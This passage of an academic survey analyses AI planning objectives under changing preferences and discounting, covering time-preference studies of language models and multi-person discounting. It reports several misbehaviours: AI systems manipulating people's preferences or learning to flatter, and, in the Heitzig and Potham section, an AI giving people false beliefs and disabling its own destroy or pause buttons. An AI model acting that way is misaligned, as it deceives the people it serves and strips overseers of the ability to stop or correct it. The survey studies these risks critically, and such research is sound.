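Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planning procedure is closer to the initial-reward objective, because the AI asks citizens now to rate the states it predicts for later. This makes no difference unless utilities change. If they do, the procedure removes the direct benefit of making people easier to satisfy, but it fails in other ways. An AI that started with the converted Bob would keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, and would convert him again if he lost his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit,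 in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he knows it might not make him happy. An AI that follows his initial wish pushes him into that life and keeps encouraging him even though he then dislikes it, rating it −10 per step.

The final-reward objective allows even more influence than the real-time one because it ignores earlier evaluations. In Bob's case, conversion is optimal even if the AI plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with the usual training of language models on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it. This could explain why such models learn to flatter.

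A lower discount factor makes slow campaigns of persuasion less worthwhile, but it also gives less weight to the later harms of influence. For example, clickbait raises a user's engagement at once but erodes their trust over time, so a short-sighted system recommends it when a far-sighted one would not.

ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, first rules out every policy that any attainable version of the person would rate below inaction. Of the remaining policies, it accepts any that cannot be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This protects both Bobs, but only by requiring the AI to do nothing. It also requires a definition of inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to give in practice. This is especially hard for a government, since leaving a tax unchanged also shapes people's lives and wants.

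The formal model cannot show which influence is legitimate. Bob's numbers could equally describe an addiction treatment that the patient resists at first and is later grateful for. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics with a different story can make the influence seem desirable. They conclude that designers have to trade off caution, which may mean doing nothing, against contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

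### Social choice with changing preferences

Kulkarni and Neth (2020) try to derive an objective from axioms in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*. In their model, the state is the list of everyone's current utility functions, and the action is the option that society chooses. Each choice affects which utility functions people have next. They require the reward for a choice to satisfy weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, to treat people alike, and to compare people's gains and losses but not their utility levels. As with fixed preferences, these four conditions hold exactly when the reward ranks the options by the sum of people's current utilities.

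Kulkarni and Neth write the reward as f(sum), where f is any increasing function. They then assume the usual recursion for values over time, so the best policies maximise the expected discounted total of f(sum). But the axioms do not determine f, and the choice of f can matter a lot, as the example of the geometric mean and its logarithm shows.

Even a single f goes beyond the four conditions, which concern only how options rank for people with given utility functions. Suppose we added a bonus to the reward whenever the population held certain preferences, whatever option society chose. These rankings would stay the same, so all four conditions would still hold, but the AI would have a reason to create a population with those preferences. The conditions therefore do not determine how to weigh the satisfaction of people as they are against that of people as they might become, which is the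 question in Bob's case.

Kulkarni and Neth also reject a principle that would have protected him. Earlier work by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia held that society should never choose an option if all its members currently prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth reply that the unpopular option may lead to a much better future. Their reply is convincing when the better future consists of higher returns on an investment, but less so when the future scores better only because the AI has changed what people want. Their criterion treats both cases alike.

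### Giving up preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give changing preferences as one reason not to align AI with preferences at all. They reject the view, close to Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, that aligning an AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values as needed, so preferences shift with time and context. Some of those values may have no common measure, in which case no single number represents a person's view of a state.

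They also object that rewards for single steps cannot express preferences about how things unfold. Suppose one society's welfare rises from 1 to 5 to 9, while another's falls from 9 to 5 to 1. Many people would prefer the improvement, but at γ = 0.9 the decline scores 14.3 and the improvement 12.8, because the discounted sum is always highest when the best levels come first. A designer could include past welfare in the state and let W reward progress, but W would no longer measure only how well off people are at the time.

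Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Such a standard could forbid a recommender system from converting Bob, however content he would be afterwards. It would be less useful for choosing between two permissible tax policies that would affect people for fifty years. Standards can also change, and the AI may influence the people who negotiate them.

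Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, keep the discounted sum but replace welfare with people's ability to achieve whatever they might want. Since actual preferences change and cannot be reliably identified, their AI forms no beliefs about them. It considers a wide range of possible goals g and estimates the probability v(s, g) that a person in state s would achieve each one if they pursued it, given their limited knowledge and rationality. The person's power, in bits, is

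$$P(s)=\log_2\sum_g v(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

An exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit of power, while someone who can bring about any one of four outcomes with probability 1/2 has 0 bits. Probabilities have a natural zero and unit, so using them avoids the difficulty of comparing utilities between people.

Each person then contributes −2 to the power −P, which is −1 at 0 bits, −0.5 at 1 bit and close to 0 at high levels. This protects a person's last binary choice, because taking it away lowers the total by 0.5, and no increase in the power of one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for that. Two such people can make up for it if, for example, each goes from 1 bit to 3, which raises the total by 0.75. The AI adds up the contributions, applies a further function that penalises times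 of low power more heavily, and sums the results over time with a discount factor. Heitzig and Potham therefore choose explicitly how much a good period can make up for a bad one, whereas in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's approach the form of the power mean determines this.

An AI of this kind gains nothing by making Bob easier to satisfy, since it ignores what he wants. But it also ignores how much different choices matter. If the list of goals includes three brands of cereal, a free choice among them counts as 1.6 bits, more than the 1 bit for a free choice between emigrating and staying.

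The zero point also causes trouble here, because every term in the sum is negative. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, the function that penalises low power applies an exponent of 1.1 to the absolute value of the total. Two people with 1 bit each score −1 per step, and one person with 1 bit scores −0.47. If the AI counted only the living, a death could therefore raise the score, and an empty world would have the best possible score of 0. Counting the dead as people with almost no power would prevent this, but someone would still have to decide who belongs in the sum. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics may arise.

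In the experiment, a human in a small grid world could not get through a locked door, and the AI did not know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way. Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other simple situations is less reassuring. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this increased people's overall ability to reach their goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself very helpful, it might also disable a pause button. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach, and for tests with real people in large environments where safety is critical.

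## The discount factor and the arguments about it

The weights after the first T steps add up to γᵀ/(1−γ), and all the weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so the later steps carry a fraction γᵀ of the total weight.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Share beyond 10 steps | Share beyond 100 steps | Share beyond 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
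| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Suppose welfare always lies between 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 100 steps contributes less than 0.003 points to the total. An AI would therefore accept the worst possible welfare from step 101 onwards in return for a gain of 0.003 at the first step. With γ = 0.999, the same steps can contribute up to about 9,000 points.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the average number of steps from the present, with each step weighted by its discount. For each γ in the table, 35 to 37% of the total weight lies beyond this horizon, so it is not a cut-off.

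How heavily a given γ discounts the future depends on the length of a time step. If a designer chooses 0.99 for yearly steps and later switches to monthly steps without changing it, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 years to 100 months, and the share of weight beyond a century falls from 37% to 0.0006%. To keep the original weights, the designer has to use the twelfth root of 0.99, about 0.99916, as the monthly factor.

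### Impatience

Berdoz and Wattenhofer discount future welfare because people prefer immediate rewards. That preference justifies a rule for governments only if people give their own later welfare less weight, and if a society should weigh welfare over time as its members weigh their own.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, reject the second premise. Someone who spends their pension early bears the consequences themselves, whereas a government's impatience can harm people who are not yet born. At a rate of 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts half as much as an identical life that starts today. They see no reason why impatience about one's own affairs should justify this. They also dismiss market interest rates as a guide, because these result from many individual choices in imperfect markets and are not a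 judgement about what society owes to anyone.

This objection has less force inside Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model, where the population never changes, so the people who gain early are the same people who lose later. But the model is meant for governments, whose decisions today can affect people a century from now, almost none of whom have been born. Even for a single person, impatience may be a mistake. The economist Arthur Pigou attributed it to a defect in our ability to see ahead. If he was right, an AI that acts in people's interests has no reason to copy it.

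The case for treating all times alike is older than the mathematics of discounting. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the date of a person's existence makes no difference to the value of their happiness. In his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, although he discounted at a constant rate later in the same paper. He also once told friends that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value at compound interest. Derek Parfit compared time with space. Nobody thinks an injury matters less by some percentage for every yard between us and the victim, and he considered a percentage for every year no easier to justify.

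A possible reply is that morality permits some partiality. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that we may favour those more closely related to us, so each generation may count for somewhat less than the one before. This would justify discounting by generation, not by year. The argument is more plausible for a parent than for an institution that serves everyone. Governments favour their own citizens over foreigners, but this gives them little reason to discount the people who will live in the country in 2150, since they will be its citizens too.

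### The Stern and Nordhaus rates

The best-known dispute about pure time preference concerns climate policy. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a rate of 0.1% a year. William Nordhaus, an economist who models the climate and the economy, used 1.5% in his 2007 model. In an earlier version, the rate started at 3% and declined to 1% over 300 years. A yearly rate ρ corresponds to a yearly discount factor γ = 1/(1+ρ).

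| | Pure time preference | γ per year | Effective horizon | Weight beyond a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 0.9990 | 1,001 years | 90% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 0.9852 | 68 years | 23% |

One life today counts as much as about 1,700 equally good lives 500 years from now at Nordhaus's rate, and as much as 1.6 at Stern's.

Economists usually discount money, which requires a different rate. The standard formula is

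$$r=\rho+\theta g,$$

where r is the discount rate for consumption, ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If θ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the consumption. The term θg can therefore justify discounting a future dollar even if future welfare counts in full.

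Stern combined a pure time preference rate of 0.1% with a θ of 1 and growth of about 1.3%, which gives r = 1.4%. Nordhaus combined a rate of 1.5% with a θ of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives r = 5.5%. A million dollars of damage a century from now is then worth about $249,000 today at Stern's discount rate and $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference accounts for a factor of about 4 in this difference, and the treatment of growth accounts for a factor of about 13.

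Arrow considered the growth term fairly uncontroversial, in contrast to ρ. But its value depends on how consumption changes. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that severe climate change could make later generations poorer, and then an extra unit of consumption might be worth more to them than to us. With ρ = 0.1%, θ = 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the discount rate r is −1.9%.

The discounted welfare sum already accounts for growth if extra income adds less to people's utility as they get richer. Its γ should therefore be set from ρ, the rate of pure time preference, alone. A designer who set γ from a 5.5% return on investments would count growth twice and give only 0.5% of the total weight to the time after the first century.

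Some decisions do not depend on ρ, the rate of pure time preference. Kenneth Arrow, who accepted some discounting of future generations, wrote in 2007 that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough to hold despite the disagreement about ρ. But Stern observed that a modeller can make any estimate of damages as small as they like by raising ρ.

### Koopmans's axioms

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a more abstract argument in 1960. He did not assume impatience but asked what a ranking of infinite streams must look like if it meets certain conditions. Applied to welfare streams, they are roughly as follows:

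- **Continuity.** If two streams differ by very little at every time, they differ by very little in value.
- **Sensitivity.** What happens in the first period can affect the value of a stream.
- **Independence.** The ranking of first-period outcomes does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first period.
- **Stationarity.** If two streams have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change how they rank.
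- **Extremes.** There is a best stream and a worst stream.

Koopmans showed that these conditions imply impatience over at least part of the range of possible streams. If independence also covers trade-offs between the first two periods, the ranking must be by a discounted sum with γ below 1.

If early welfare matters at all, continuity forces impatience. Compare a steady welfare of 5 with a stream that starts at 4 and then stays at 5 + ε forever, where ε is a small positive number. If all periods count equally, the second stream is better however small ε is, because its gains exceed the initial loss after 1/ε periods. As ε shrinks to zero, the second stream approaches 4 followed by 5 forever, and continuity requires this limit to be at least as good as the steady stream. But the limit is worse, because it is lower in the first period and never higher.

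Discounting removes the conflict, because the later gains are then worth only εγ/(1−γ), which shrinks along with ε. At γ = 0.99, the sacrifice in the first period is worthwhile only if ε is above about 0.0101.

Arrow considered the argument crushing, but its continuity axiom assumes much of what the argument is supposed to establish. The axiom implies that a benefit that is tiny at every moment is tiny in total, even if it lasts forever. Someone who counts all times equally has good reason to deny that.

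Chichilnisky and colleagues add that Koopmans designed his conditions for a single consumer who plans their own spending, and that in 1965 he professed an ethical preference for neutrality between generations. They also note that the problem arises only if the ranking has to cover every conceivable infinite stream. They show that if utilities are bounded and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, the expected undiscounted total is finite as well, and it treats everyone alike. (For an unrestricted set of streams, the conflict between continuity and equal treatment is one of several impossibility theorems.)

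Arrow also took a second argument from Koopmans, which he called the weak one: without pure time preference, the present generation would have to save far too much. We can see this in a simple growth model in which capital always earns a return of r and nothing else produces income. Consumption on the best path grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/θ, and to sustain this growth people must save a share (r − ρ)/(θr) of their income. With a return of 4%, the shares are as follows:

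| Pure time preference | Share saved if θ = 1 | Share saved if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 49% |
| 1.5% | 62.5% | 31% |

An AI that used a γ close to 1 might well impose such sacrifices, so the objection matters in practice. But a higher θ reduces saving too, and in this example doubling θ reduces it more than raising ρ from 0.1% to 1.5% does. A higher θ also addresses the complaint that poorer early generations give up a great deal for richer later ones, whereas pure time preference would favour the early generations even if they were richer.

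### The chance that the world ends

If there may be nobody left to benefit, later welfare deserves less weight even if dates do not matter in themselves. Suppose that society faces the same probability h of extinction in every step. The probability that it survives t steps is (1 − h)ᵗ. If welfare after extinction counts as 0, the expected undiscounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-h)^t\,W(s_{t+1}),$$

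apart from a constant factor for the risk in the first step. This is the discounted welfare sum with γ = 1 − h. Sidgwick already allowed for the greater uncertainty of distant effects, and the economist James Mirrlees explicitly discounted for the likelihood of extinction in 1967. The Stern Review adopted this reason as the only sound one for giving future welfare less weight. Its rate of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century.

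This argument supports only as much discounting as there is risk. To justify γ = 0.95 per year this way, a designer would have to believe that society has a 5% chance of ending each year. The argument also depends on the zero point of welfare, as any comparison with extinction does.

Unlike impatience, the risk of extinction may depend on what the AI does. If W is always 6, reducing the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles the expected undiscounted total from 6,000 to 12,000. An AI that used γ = 0.999 and left extinction out of its model would assign no value to this reduction. If it included extinction among the possible states but kept γ at 0.999, it would count the risk twice, and the total would rise only from 3,000 to 4,000. Extinction therefore belongs in the transition probabilities, and γ should reflect only the other reasons for discounting.

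Chichilnisky and colleagues apply the survival probability to each person rather than to each step. Larger generations carry more weight, so the weights can increase over time while the expected population grows. The choice makes no difference in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model, where the population is constant.

Discounting only for the risk of extinction can still prevent the distant future from reversing a ranking. Chichilnisky and colleagues call a criterion a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one future above another, there is some date after which no change to either future can reverse the ranking. Every discounted sum with bounded welfare has this property. If welfare is between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.99, no changes after step 757 can reverse a lead of 1 point in the discounted sum. They regard this as a possible objection to their own approach.

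### When the risk is uncertain

Our uncertainty about the probability of extinction changes how the weights decline. Suppose the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The expected weight of year t is then the average of 0.999ᵗ and 0.98ᵗ. The table compares this with the weight under a known risk of 1.05%, the average of the two risks.

| Year | Weight if the risk is known to be 1.05% | Weight if it is 0.1% or 2% | Yearly discount rate in the uncertain case |
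|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.34% |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.14% |
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.10% |

The discount rate falls over time even though the risk is constant in both cases. In the high-risk case, society probably won't last 200 years, so that case contributes almost nothing to expected welfare in year 200. If people are still alive then, there is a 98% chance that the risk was 0.1% all along. The expected weights add up to 525 years, compared with 95 for the known risk.

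The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about interest rates in 1998. He averaged the discount factors of several possible scenarios instead of their rates, and concluded that we should discount the far future at the lowest rate we consider possible. An AI that uses a single γ based on the best estimate of the risk therefore gives the far future too little weight. The designer should instead model the uncertainty about the risk, for example by making the AI's current risk estimate part of the state.

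### Keeping the total finite

Without discounting, an endless future with steady positive welfare and one that is twice as good at every step both have infinite totals, so the totals can't rank them. Any γ below 1 solves this when welfare is bounded, so this argument doesn't determine whether a designer should use 0.9 or 0.999999.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that a technical problem about infinite cases should not change how we rank finite ones. He proposes using hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite quantities of different sizes. If ω is the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, so the better future has the larger total. Future B from the first section, with a total of 6ω, likewise beats future A, with 2ω + 40. Neither comparison needs a discount factor. Some sums remain indeterminate, especially those that keep swinging up and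 down, so the method does not settle every comparison.

Another way to keep the total finite is to stop counting welfare after a fixed date. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives his idealised agent a long but finite lifetime because the total reward might otherwise have no limit. This would be an odd choice for a government, because if the last year that counted were 2200, the AI would have no incentive to prevent society from collapsing in 2201.

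### Keeping to a plan

A practical advantage of a fixed γ is that an AI does not abandon its plans merely because time has passed. Suppose a government can spend a reserve fund in year 10 for a gain of 10 welfare points, or in year 11 for a gain of 15. With γ = 0.9, the present values are 3.5 and 4.7, so waiting is better. When year 10 arrives, the values are 10 and 13.5, and waiting is still better.

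Hyperbolic discounting gives a benefit after a delay of D years the weight 1/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose a government can spend a fund in year 10 for a benefit of 10, or in year 11 for a benefit of 15. With k = 1, the present values in year 0 are 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/12 = 1.25, so the government plans to wait until year 11. In year 10, the values are 10 and 15/2 = 7.5, so it spends the fund at once. The government changes its plan without learning anything new, because a one-year delay reduces a benefit's weight much more when it begins now than when it begins ten years from now.

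The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in the mid-1950s. If weights depend only on the delay, such reversals are avoided only when each further step of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, which gives γᵗ. Someone who discounts in any other way can either try to bind their later self or plan only what that later self will be willing to carry out. An AI with hyperbolic weights would face the same choice, and the recursion that makes the discounted welfare sum easy to compute would no longer find plans the AI would follow.

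Discount rates that fall because the risk of extinction is uncertain do not cause preference reversals. An AI planning today would compare years 200 and 201 at a rate of 0.14%. If society survived until year 200, the AI would have lowered its estimate of the risk by then and would still compare those two years at 0.14%. A hyperbolic discounter instead returns to its highest rate every time it replans.

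However, consistency is not evidence that a plan is good, since an AI with γ = 0.5 per year would also be consistent while giving almost no weight to most of the next century.

### Time preference in language models

A language model acting as a planner may apply its own time preferences. Researchers have begun to measure these, usually by asking models to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later.

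*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now, and fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these estimates. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale, although the main analysis excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to yield a curve.

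The researchers conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future, since a hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays. But the same shape produces the reversal in the reserve fund example. If a government consulted such a model each year, it might keep postponing a sacrifice that the model had recommended the year before.

*EconEvals* (2025) had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. Each question appeared 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time. The study then fitted a yearly interest rate to each model's choices, with a higher rate indicating more impatient choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 11.3%. Most models were fairly consistent, with reliability scores between 0.75 and 0.98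 out of 1. In a further test with six models, adding one of 36 names for the user had little effect, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation.

These figures are discount rates for money. A user who can turn $100 into $105 by investing it for a year has reason to prefer $100 now to $103 next year, however much they care about their future welfare, so a model that advises them to take the $100 may have no pure time preference at all. If the figures were used as rates of pure time preference, even the lowest would put only about 2% of the total weight on welfare more than a century away.

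A comparison with people comes from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which used a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices. It describes each respondent by the k of a hyperbolic curve, with delays in days:

| Respondents | k | Value today of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $52 |
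| Human control group | 0.013 | $17 |
| Heroin-dependent patients | 0.025 | $10 |

The models were much more patient than the people. When the researchers told the two Qwen models to answer as a heroin user, k rose by a factor of about 1.6, while it differed by a factor of about 2 between the human groups. The human choices would be a poor basis for γ, because few people would want a government to treat next year's welfare as worth 17% of this year's.

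Other experiments cast doubt on whether models have stable time preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. Most models, including several that reason before they answer, did not respond to these changes in the regular way that discounting predicts. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a prompt can shift the choices. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose the later options when the prompt was future-oriented, but adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for.

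A model's score can be stable across users' names, as in *EconEvals*, and still shift a lot when the prompt mentions the future, since a name gives the model no reason to be more patient. A government that used a language model as its planner would therefore have to specify γ and test whether the model's choices follow it. *EconEvals* includes a simple test of this kind, in which the prompt states the user's interest rate. All 15 models chose correctly in at least 94% of cases, but the test covered only sums of money and delays of up to five years.

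## When people discount the future at different rates

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's criterion applies one discount factor to everyone, although some people care much more about later years than others do. An AI that serves several people could instead discount each person's utility by that person's own factor γᵢ and add up the results:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_i^{\,t}\,u_i(s_{t+1})\right].$$

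Bahmani and colleagues use a sum of this kind to measure social welfare. If everyone has the same discount factor, it ranks policies in the same order as the discounted sum of average utility. If the discount factors differ, the best policy can change even when everyone gets the same utility at every step.

### The hotel example

Alice and Bob own a hotel that pays each of them 3 million dollars a year. If they renovate and expand it, each loses 1 million that year instead of earning 3 million, then earns 6 million every year after. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

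If they never invest, Alice's discounted total is 3/(1 − 2/3) = 9 and Bob's is 4.5. If they invest at once, Alice gets −1 + 12 = 11 and Bob gets −1 + 3 = 2. Investing therefore gains Alice 2 and costs Bob 2.5. A delay of k years multiplies her gain by (2/3)ᵏ and his loss by (1/3)ᵏ, so the joint total is

$$13.5+2\left(\tfrac23\right)^k-2.5\left(\tfrac13\right)^k.$$

| Years before investing | Alice | Bob | Joint total |
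|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| 4 | 9.40 | 4.47 | 13.86 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years, which neither owner would choose alone. The delay removes 89% of Bob's loss but only 56% of Alice's gain.

This result depends on how we compare the two owners. Alice's discount weights add up to 3 and Bob's to 1.5, so an extra million every year counts twice as much if it goes to Alice. If we rescale each owner's weights to add up to 1, the best wait is three years.

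### Why the present state is not enough

The hotel stays in the same state throughout the wait, so a policy that depends only on the state and doesn't randomise must invest either at once or never, for a total of 13 or 13.5. Investing with probability 1/4 each year raises the expected total to 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues assign the 1/4 probability to leaving the hotel as it is, but that would give only 13.25.) The best probability, about 0.19, gives 13.68, still well below 14.11.

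If everyone had the same discount factor, the problem would not arise, because a year's delay would shrink the gain and the loss by the same proportion.

Suppose the planner waits two years and then starts afresh, giving both owners full weight again. It faces the same table as before, so it waits another two years, and by repeating this it never renovates the hotel. Foreseeing this doesn't change the planner's decision, because investing now always scores 13 and every kind of waiting, even waiting forever, scores at least 13.5.

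To carry out the original plan, it has to keep discounting from the original date. By year 2, Alice's utility has a weight of 4/9 and Bob's 1/9, so she counts four times as much as he does. Investing immediately is best once this ratio reaches 2.5.

### Computing the best plan

Bahmani and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far, and that this plan eventually depends only on the state. Their algorithm first finds the policy that is best for the most patient person, breaking ties in favour of the next most patient, and so on. This policy is right in the long run because the weights of less patient people shrink faster.

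The algorithm then checks whether early departures from this policy would raise the total. For Alice, the long-run policy is to invest. Postponing the investment by one year lowers her welfare by 0.67 and raises Bob's by 1.67, as valued in the year of the decision. The joint gain from postponing, discounted to the start, is 1 in year 0 and 0.11 in year 1, but −0.11 in year 2. The planner therefore postpones twice and then invests, for a total of 13 + 1 + 0.11 = 14.11. In larger problems, the algorithm lists the possible states step by step until no further departure can raise the total, then works backwards from there.

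The running time grows polynomially with the size of the model, provided that no two discount factors are too close together. Specifically, for neighbouring factors λ > μ, 1/(λ/μ − 1) must not exceed some polynomial in the size of the model. When two factors are close, the less patient person's weight falls only slightly faster than the other's, so an early advantage for that person can take very long to fade. In one of the paper's examples, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the algorithm has to look 762 steps ahead. With factors of 100/199 and 101/201, it has to look 120,324 steps ahead.

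In these examples, the late steps hardly matter. At a factor of about 0.525, the weight of step 762 is below 10⁻²¹², so a planner could stop much earlier and lose practically nothing. The delay matters more when the factors are close to 1. Suppose some citizens discount at Stern's rate of 0.1% a year and others at Nordhaus's 1.5%, and an action gives the impatient group 100 points for every point the patient group loses. The action raises the total in any year up to 331, when the patient group's weight is still about 0.72.

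Forbidding memory lowers the achievable total and also makes the problem harder. Bahmani and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy based on the state alone reaches a given total, even for two people with identical rewards. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The proof encodes a logic puzzle that involves assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list holds. The planner reaches the same state by a short or a long path and must choose between a loss followed by gains and a gain followed by losses. With discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, the first option is better after the long path and the second is better after the short one. A planner with a step counter can choose differently after each path, but one without it must make the same choice after both, and fitting these choices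 together amounts to solving the puzzle.

In tests on randomly generated models with two people, the algorithm's running time grew linearly with the number of states, up to 2,000 states. It also grew linearly in a test with six people and up to 100,000 states, but that measurement excludes the time spent solving the ordinary one-person problems, which took longest. In models with 30 states, the running time fell from about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other to about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. The ratio between Stern's and Nordhaus's yearly discount factors is only 1.014, which is closer than any pair in that test.

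### Why a common factor conflicts with unanimity

Jackson and Yariv (2011, *Collective Dynamic Choice*) show that reversals like the hotel planner's are typical of groups. In their example, Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. If each gets 10 units of utility today, their total is 20. If each gets 15 units tomorrow, their discounted total is 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so together they choose the 10 today. If both options are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and they prefer to wait for the 15. Each of them discounts consistently, but as a group they are present-biased, meaning that they become less patient as the options get closer.

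The same happens with any weighted sum of utilities for people who share a utility function but have different discount factors. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight for a delay of t steps is proportional to 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting. Jackson and Yariv also had laboratory subjects choose payments for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were present-biased in these choices, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

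One might hope that a compromise factor would avoid the problem. An AI could use 1/2 for Alice and Bob, the average of their factors. Suppose it can give each of them 24 points now, take away 100 next year and give back 100 the year after:

| Discount factor | Value of the offer |
|---|---|
| Alice, 2/3 | 24 − 66.7 + 44.4 = +1.8 |
| Bob, 1/3 | 24 − 33.3 + 11.1 = +1.8 |
| The AI, 1/2 | 24 − 50 + 25 = −1 |

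Both want the deal, but the AI refuses it. Jackson and Yariv prove that any smooth group utility function with a constant discount rate will sometimes go against unanimous preferences like this, unless it follows one person's preferences and ignores everyone whose preferences differ. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because a group can prefer one stream to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

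Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar impossibility for an AI that combines several objectives, which may belong to different people or to one person. The axioms are:

- The preferences of each person and of the group satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that an expected value can represent them.
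- Preferences are dynamically consistent: what we want today for tomorrow is what we will want tomorrow.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
- The rule works for any set of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can affect the result.

By a 1955 theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first and third axioms make the group's value a weighted sum of individual values. If the group's preferences depend only on the present state, the weights w are the same today and tomorrow. Now consider a change of plan that takes effect tomorrow and raises Alice's value, as measured tomorrow, by x and Bob's by y. Dynamic consistency requires the group to discount the combined change by some factor γ, while today's weighted sum discounts each person's change separately:

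$$\gamma\,(w_A x+w_B y)=w_A\gamma_A x+w_B\gamma_B y.$$

This can hold for every x and y only if γ equals both Alice's factor and Bob's. For the hotel investment, x is 2 and y is −2.5. With equal weights, investing next year is worth +0.5 when judged today, but −0.5 when judged next year.

Pitis also gives an example in which replanning leads to the worst result. Each day an agent either works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted at 0.9, or plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted at 0.5. Working every day is worth 3.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, the most of any plan. But an agent that replans every day always chooses to play that day and start working the next, so it plays every day, which is worth only 1.00.

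### Letting the weights shift

The proof fails if the weights can change over time. Pitis fixes the problem by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor after every step. Alice's and Bob's weights are then 1 and 1 at the start, 2/3 and 1/3 after a year, and 4/9 and 1/9 after two years. With these weights, the AI invests on schedule. The AI only has to add one number per person to the state, instead of the whole history. When the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how much time has passed, so Bahmani and colleagues' step counter is enough. Pitis also allows discount factors that vary with the state and the action, in which case the weights depend on the path the system has taken.

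Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, explain how this fits with Jackson and Yariv's theorem. They distinguish time consistency, where a plan that is best today stays best tomorrow, from time invariance, where the group judges the future the same way at every date. The theorem assumes both. A group can be time-consistent without a dictator if it gives up time invariance, and for a weighted sum this requires the shift in weights that Pitis proposes.

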